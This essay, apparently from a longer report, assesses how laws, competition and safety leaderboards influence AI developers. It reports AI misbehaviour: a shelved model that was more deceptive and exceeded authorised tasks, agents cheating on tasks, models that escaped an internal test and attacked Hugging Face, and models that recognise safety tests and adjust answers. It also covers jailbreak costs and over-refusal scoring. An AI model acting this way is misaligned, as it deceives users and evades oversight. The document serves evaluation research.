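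The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and its Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues graded, seven signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed part of it and Meta didn't sign. The Act's obligations took effect in August 2025, and penalties apply from August 2026.

Wan and colleagues found a sign of the code's influence in Google's framework, which now covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code lists. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the transparency index, also helped write the code, so the team isn't entirely neutral about its influence, but anyone can compare the two documents.

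Laws are a more likely cause of the recent framework updates than grades, because they explain the timing and some of the content. They don't explain why the frameworks exist, since Anthropic and its main rivals had them before these laws. The laws also hadn't changed every company by June 2026. Mistral had signed the European code but had no framework and the lowest score in the index.

Training data disclosure should soon provide a better test of whether law changes developers' behavior more than grading does. The transparency index has graded developers on describing their data since 2023, with little success. In 2025 they earned only 15% of the points for basic properties such as the data's size and languages. The AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If scores on this topic rise sharply in the next edition while other scores stay flat, the law will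 probably be the reason.

European law could also make AI safer without raising either public score. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from developers, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

### Wider testing by outsiders

Some developers also let more outsiders test their models. In the 2026 index, reviewers praised OpenAI for its range of external testers and noted that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations. Yet the panel cut Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk-assessment grades from a B to a C+, using the same six indicators as before.

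Reviewers objected that some developers paid their testers, and that OpenAI had finished external testing only "after some period of broad internal use". No company had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm, and it would come closer to measuring safety than a count of testers does.

Government pressure is probably a stronger cause of wider testing than the index. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its abilities. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. These requests delayed or limited sales, which no grade has done. The six largest developers' promise to hire outside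 auditors also came from the White House accord.

Developers may also expect stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. A company that expects such a law has reason to build up its testing early, whatever its safety grade.

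### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all committed to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. By June 2026, the Institute's reviewers judged that all four had weakened or abandoned these commitments. Anthropic replaced its promise with one to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

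Competition is the most likely cause, because some of the new policies explicitly mention competitors. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that continue, as the models of an AI race predict.

SB 53 may have added to the pressure. Because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, making a firm promise is now legally riskier than making a vague one. This resembles the earlier problem of compulsory disclosure of test results discouraging testing. But the law can't have started the retreat, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53.

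The grades did little to prevent Anthropic's retreat from a safety promise. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B-. Reviewers also considered its detailed thresholds, threat modelling and plans for outside review, which presumably outweighed the lost promise.

If the panel had cut Anthropic's framework grade from a B- to a D, the company's overall score would have fallen by about 0.28, to 2.38, and it would still have had a C+ and first place. Dropping the promise to pause unilaterally lowers a company's score by at most a fraction of a grade, whereas carrying out such a pause could cost it billions of dollars in sales.

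A company can weaken a promise without acting less safely. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the new wording may just be more honest. A conditional promise can even help, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms stop in time when each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. But one firm has to stop first, and the Institute notes that none of the companies that support a joint pause has promised to do so, and that their proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

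### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model without waiting for its rivals. Reuters reported that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

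This is better evidence of caution than a published framework, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. The immediate cause was an internal standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases more generally, though that is its own account.

Competition for customers may have supported OpenAI's decision to hold back the model. A business that lets an AI system handle its files or payments would suffer directly if the system lied or exceeded its instructions, so releasing the model could have damaged sales. The case is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable model that was dangerous mainly to people other than its customers.

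The government, which had intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 a few months earlier, could also have influenced OpenAI, but there is no sign that public grades did. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence in June, and in early December it still listed the July edition of its index as the latest, so OpenAI hasn't yet received any credit in the index for the decision.

The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company might accept a month's delay but refuse an open-ended pause, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

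OpenAI has since disclosed what may be a larger step. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI said in a proposal published on 30 November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. It isn't clear whether this was GPT-6.1 Astra or another model. If rivals learned of the stop only from the proposal, they couldn't respond to it for about two months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay makes firms stop too late.

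## AI models: what safety leaderboards measure and reward

Safety leaderboards rank AI models by how they behave in tests, not by what their developers publish. Many of the tests cover less than their names suggest.

### Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft's safety ranking on Foundry, which Liu announced in June 2025, is the main example of a platform scoring the models it sells. It uses HarmBench, a public collection, released in 2024, of requests for harmful material. The requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and copyright violations. Automated evaluators label each reply, and a model's score is its "attack success rate", the share of requests it complies with.

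Microsoft says it sends each request directly, with no attempt to trick the model, so the test involves no attacks despite its name. Microsoft also turns off Foundry's own safety filters. The product may therefore be safer than the score suggests for a customer who keeps those filters on, and less safe for one whose users try to get round the model's safeguards.

The chart that plots quality against safety compares a broad measure with a narrow one. Microsoft now calculates quality from eight sets of questions and tasks, including one on how well a model uses software tools, while the safety score still comes from HarmBench alone. A hospital group that wants an AI agent to book appointments can check how well a model uses tools, but has no score for how safely it does so.

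Microsoft also ranks models separately on particular risks, and these rankings need careful reading. One measures how well a model recognises hateful text, not whether it avoids writing it. Another tests models on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity and counts correct answers as a sign of danger, so a model with little scientific knowledge will rank well.

Microsoft acknowledges that safety benchmarks may overestimate or underestimate a model's safety in real use. It still labels the leaderboards a preview and advises against relying on preview features in production.

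Microsoft gives priority in its leaderboards to models it sells directly. In separate guidance on safety evaluations, it says it hasn't evaluated the other models on Foundry, including Anthropic's. Buyers would be wrong to assume the worst about a model without a score here, because Microsoft chose not to test it and the developer may have nothing to hide.

Microsoft sells the models it ranks and has invested heavily in OpenAI, one of the main developers on the platform. There is no sign that it has favoured any model, and doing so would be risky because anyone can run HarmBench and compare results. A public test is also easier to game, but outsiders couldn't check Microsoft's work if the questions were secret.

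### Four other leaderboards

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that includes large AI companies, launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Developers can practise on public questions, but MLCommons grades models on a secret set. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a "Very Good", OpenAI's GPT-4o a "Good" and OLMo, a research model, a "Poor". No model earned the top grade, "Excellent". A "Good" means a model fails between half and one and a half times as often as a reference system, so one "Good" model can fail three times as often as another.

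The newest of these rankings is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold when a user tries to get round them. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. These exclusions make scoring less controversial, but a bank that wants a model for loan decisions will learn nothing about discrimination from the index. The firm developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models.

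*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures a model's safety by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable "jailbreak", a way past the model's safeguards. A jailbreak counts as reliable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models in July 2026.

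| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The $14,000 figure is more than 240 times the $58 one. FAR.AI calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because it tested only some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. Experts could find many more weaknesses in some of the models.

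Gray Swan, an AI security company, has the widest coverage. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks with secret questions and 78 reports on individual models. Some benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. One measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table compares three models from November 2026, and lower figures are better.

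| Model | Safeguards fail on chemical weapons | Safeguards fail on biological weapons | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Another Google model from the same month, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

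The next table compares how the five leaderboards work.

| Leaderboard | Who runs it | What it scores | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A platform that sells the models | Compliance with direct harmful requests | No attempts to trick the model, no agents |
| AILuminate | An industry consortium | Failures across 12 hazards | Single exchanges only, broad grades |
| Artificial Analysis | A benchmarking firm | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | No bias, manipulation or privacy |
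| FAR.AI | A research nonprofit | The cost of getting past safeguards | Four models, severe misuse only |
| Gray Swan | An AI security company | Separate results for misuse, agents and other hazards | Secret questions, and fewer results for some models than others |

Agent tests matter because refusal scores miss some serious failures. A model can refuse every harmful request from a user and still cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

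### Refusing too much

If a ranking counts only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything will come first. AILuminate and Microsoft's safety score have this weakness. Microsoft's quality score includes chemistry questions that an overcautious model could refuse, so it might reveal some of that caution, but it wouldn't show whether a model refuses to help worried patients.

Artificial Analysis pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals got two thirds of the weight, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

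The weights also determine which trade-offs raise a developer's score. In this example, a stricter filter that stops an additional 1% of harmful requests improves the score as long as it blocks less than an additional 2% of harmless ones. If harmless requests on these subjects are 50 times as common as harmful ones, a filter at that limit blocks 100 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile for requests about nerve agents, but probably not for requests about safe painkiller doses.

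Scale Labs, part of an AI data company, ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by how readily they produce harmful content. It lists each model's rate of needless refusals beside that score, so a buyer such as a hospital group can decide how much caution it wants. But needless refusals don't affect a model's rank, so a developer that cares only about rank still gains by making its model refuse too much.

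### When almost every model passes

A test is saturated when most models score so well that it can no longer tell them apart. San Diego's restaurant grades had the same problem. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford database of AI tests, marks HarmBench, the benchmark Microsoft chose, as saturated, based on 81 models' replies to direct requests. The original HarmBench was harder because it also tried 16 methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

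Other standard tests have also become too easy. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tried to give developers a common standard. Developers that published safety results had generally used a narrow and inconsistent choice of tests. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models. Kaiyom and colleagues chose five benchmarks and ran them on 24 models. The Stanford database now marks at least four of the five as saturated: *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

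A model with a serious weakness can still score almost perfectly on a saturated test, and could come first on a ranking like Microsoft's. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing.

Chance also matters more when scores are close. Suppose one model would comply with 1% of all possible harmful requests and another with 2%. On a test with 400 requests, the size of HarmBench in the Stanford database, they would comply with 4 and 8 requests on average. About 15% of the time, the worse model would score at least as well as the better one.

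Newer models also increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers, according to an OpenAI finding listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

### Publishing the best of ten

Before a release, a developer usually has several versions of a model that differ in small details of their training. If it can test them all privately and publish only the best result, its score will improve by chance even if every version is equally safe.

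Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that would each comply with 2% of harmful requests. On a test with 400 requests, each version fails 8 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the versions' results are independent, the best of the ten will typically have about 4 fewer failures than average, or about 1.5 standard deviations. The developer can then publish a failure rate of 1% instead of 2% without making the model safer.

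More versions bring diminishing returns. Picking the best of two improves the score by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and picking the best of 100 improves it by about 2.5. But the first few versions take little extra work, since a developer may have made them anyway, while halving the true failure rate could take months.

A developer can privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Unlike rating shopping, this can work with a single certifier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences, so the case doesn't show that developers do the same with safety tests.

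A certifier can remove the advantage by testing the chosen version again with new questions. The version that failed only 4 times by luck will fail about 8 times on average in the second test. The certifier could also limit how many versions each developer may submit, or publish every result.

### Do the rankings agree?

Since there is no public record of harm to check leaderboards against, the next best evidence is whether different testers reach similar conclusions. If they do, the scores are more likely to reflect something real about the models.

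Some results agree across tests. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's July tests and Gray Swan's November reports, though the two organisations tested different versions. In Gray Swan's results, the OpenAI models also cheated less as agents. A developer that invests in one kind of safety may therefore do better on others, as the multitask model predicts when one kind of work makes the other easier. Three models from two companies are too few to establish this.

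Other rankings conflict. FAR.AI ranked xAI's Grok 4.5 last and found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. But F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranks a later version of Grok, 4.7 High, third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh on its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Their scores are 93.3 and 92.3, so the difference in rank may mean little. xAI could also have improved its safeguards between versions, or F5's test could be easier. A customer who saw only the two rankings couldn't tell which explanation was right.

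Rankings can also differ because they cover different harms. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores varied more by subject, averaging 95.7% across all models for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. *A Safety Report* found similar gaps in how models handle images. Scores fell as low as 44% on harmful messages hidden in memes, while the leading model gave safe answers 92% of the time on the image benchmark overall.

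Suppose model A scores 98 on misinformation and 20 on privacy, while model B scores 92 and 40. A ranks first on misinformation alone, but B ranks first on the average of the two scores, by 66 to 59. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a ranking that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, so a model's place in it also depends on which tests the Center chose.

Simple failure counts treat all failures as equally bad. Suppose two models each receive 400 requests. If one reproduces the lyrics of eight songs and the other helps with six weapons, the second has the lower failure rate. HarmBench includes both kinds of request. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry group, had proposed grading jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy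 they are to use. Security teams already rate the severity of software flaws in a similar way. The proposal would make scores more informative, but it comes from the companies whose models would be scored.

### When a safer score means a more capable model

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed the models' general capabilities and training compute. A developer could therefore present general capability gains as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

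Suppose that models usually gain 6 points on a safety test for every 10 points they gain in general ability. If a new model is 20 points more capable and scores 13 points higher on safety, its extra ability would account for 12 of those points. Customers may still benefit from all 13, since a model that understands medicine better should give safer advice. But the developer would have made most of that improvement without a safety ranking, so the ranking explains little of it.

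Later tests of safeguards are less open to this criticism. FAR.AI compared advanced models from four leading companies and still found a more than 240-fold difference in the cost of a jailbreak, which is hard to explain by ability alone. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its measure of intelligence, so buyers can look for models that are unusually safe for their ability.

Microsoft's ranking of dangerous knowledge has the opposite problem, because more capable models usually score worse. A developer could improve its score by removing knowledge that only a weapons maker needs, which would be a real gain in safety, or by making the model worse at biology in general.

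### Attackers choose the weakest model

Even an accurate ranking may do little about deliberate misuse. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so public safety depends heavily on the least secure models within reach. Suppose half the weakest model's customers switch to the strongest because of a ranking. Those customers may be better off, but an attacker can still use the weakest model as easily as before. The public becomes safer only if the weakest model's developer responds to the lost sales by improving its safeguards.

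That makes a minimum standard more useful here than a reward for coming first. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a list of attacks that every advanced model should withstand, based on defences that some developers already use. It suggests that governments could require models to meet this standard before public agencies buy them. The requirement would give developers of weak models a direct financial reason to improve, though those with few government customers might ignore it.

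The ranking itself gives the two leaders little reason to do better. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for either, so they have the same result. If Anthropic raised the true cost of jailbreaking its model from, say, $20,000 to $200,000, its score would stay at "more than $14,000" until FAR.AI tested harder.

### Have developers changed their models?

The best-documented changes followed private reports to developers and had no clear connection to a public ranking. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes FAR.AI's test of whether models would try to persuade people to support harmful causes such as violent extremism. Many did so when simply asked. FAR.AI gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later versions of these companies' models made such attempts far less often. In some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

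FAR.AI credits its disclosure with prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google. It also found a way past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before releasing the model. Both accounts come from FAR.AI, which benefits if people think its work is effective, and new models differ from old ones in many ways. Still, the accounts show that developers can act on a specific fault without waiting for customers to leave. As in Ding's model, a confidential channel let someone fix a danger without first making it public.

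Public rankings could have a similar effect, but a better score in the next edition wouldn't prove it. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret, so its July results provide a starting point for a stronger test. Suppose the published kinds of attack and the secret ones both succeed 60% of the time against a developer's weak model. A year later, the published kinds succeed 10% of the time and the secret ones 50%. About 10 percentage points of the improvement are general, and the other 40 apply only to attacks the developer knew would count. If both rates fell to 10%, the developer would have improved its safeguards as a whole. Researchers would then need to compare it with similar developers that FAR.AI hadn't ranked to find out whether the ranking caused the improvement.
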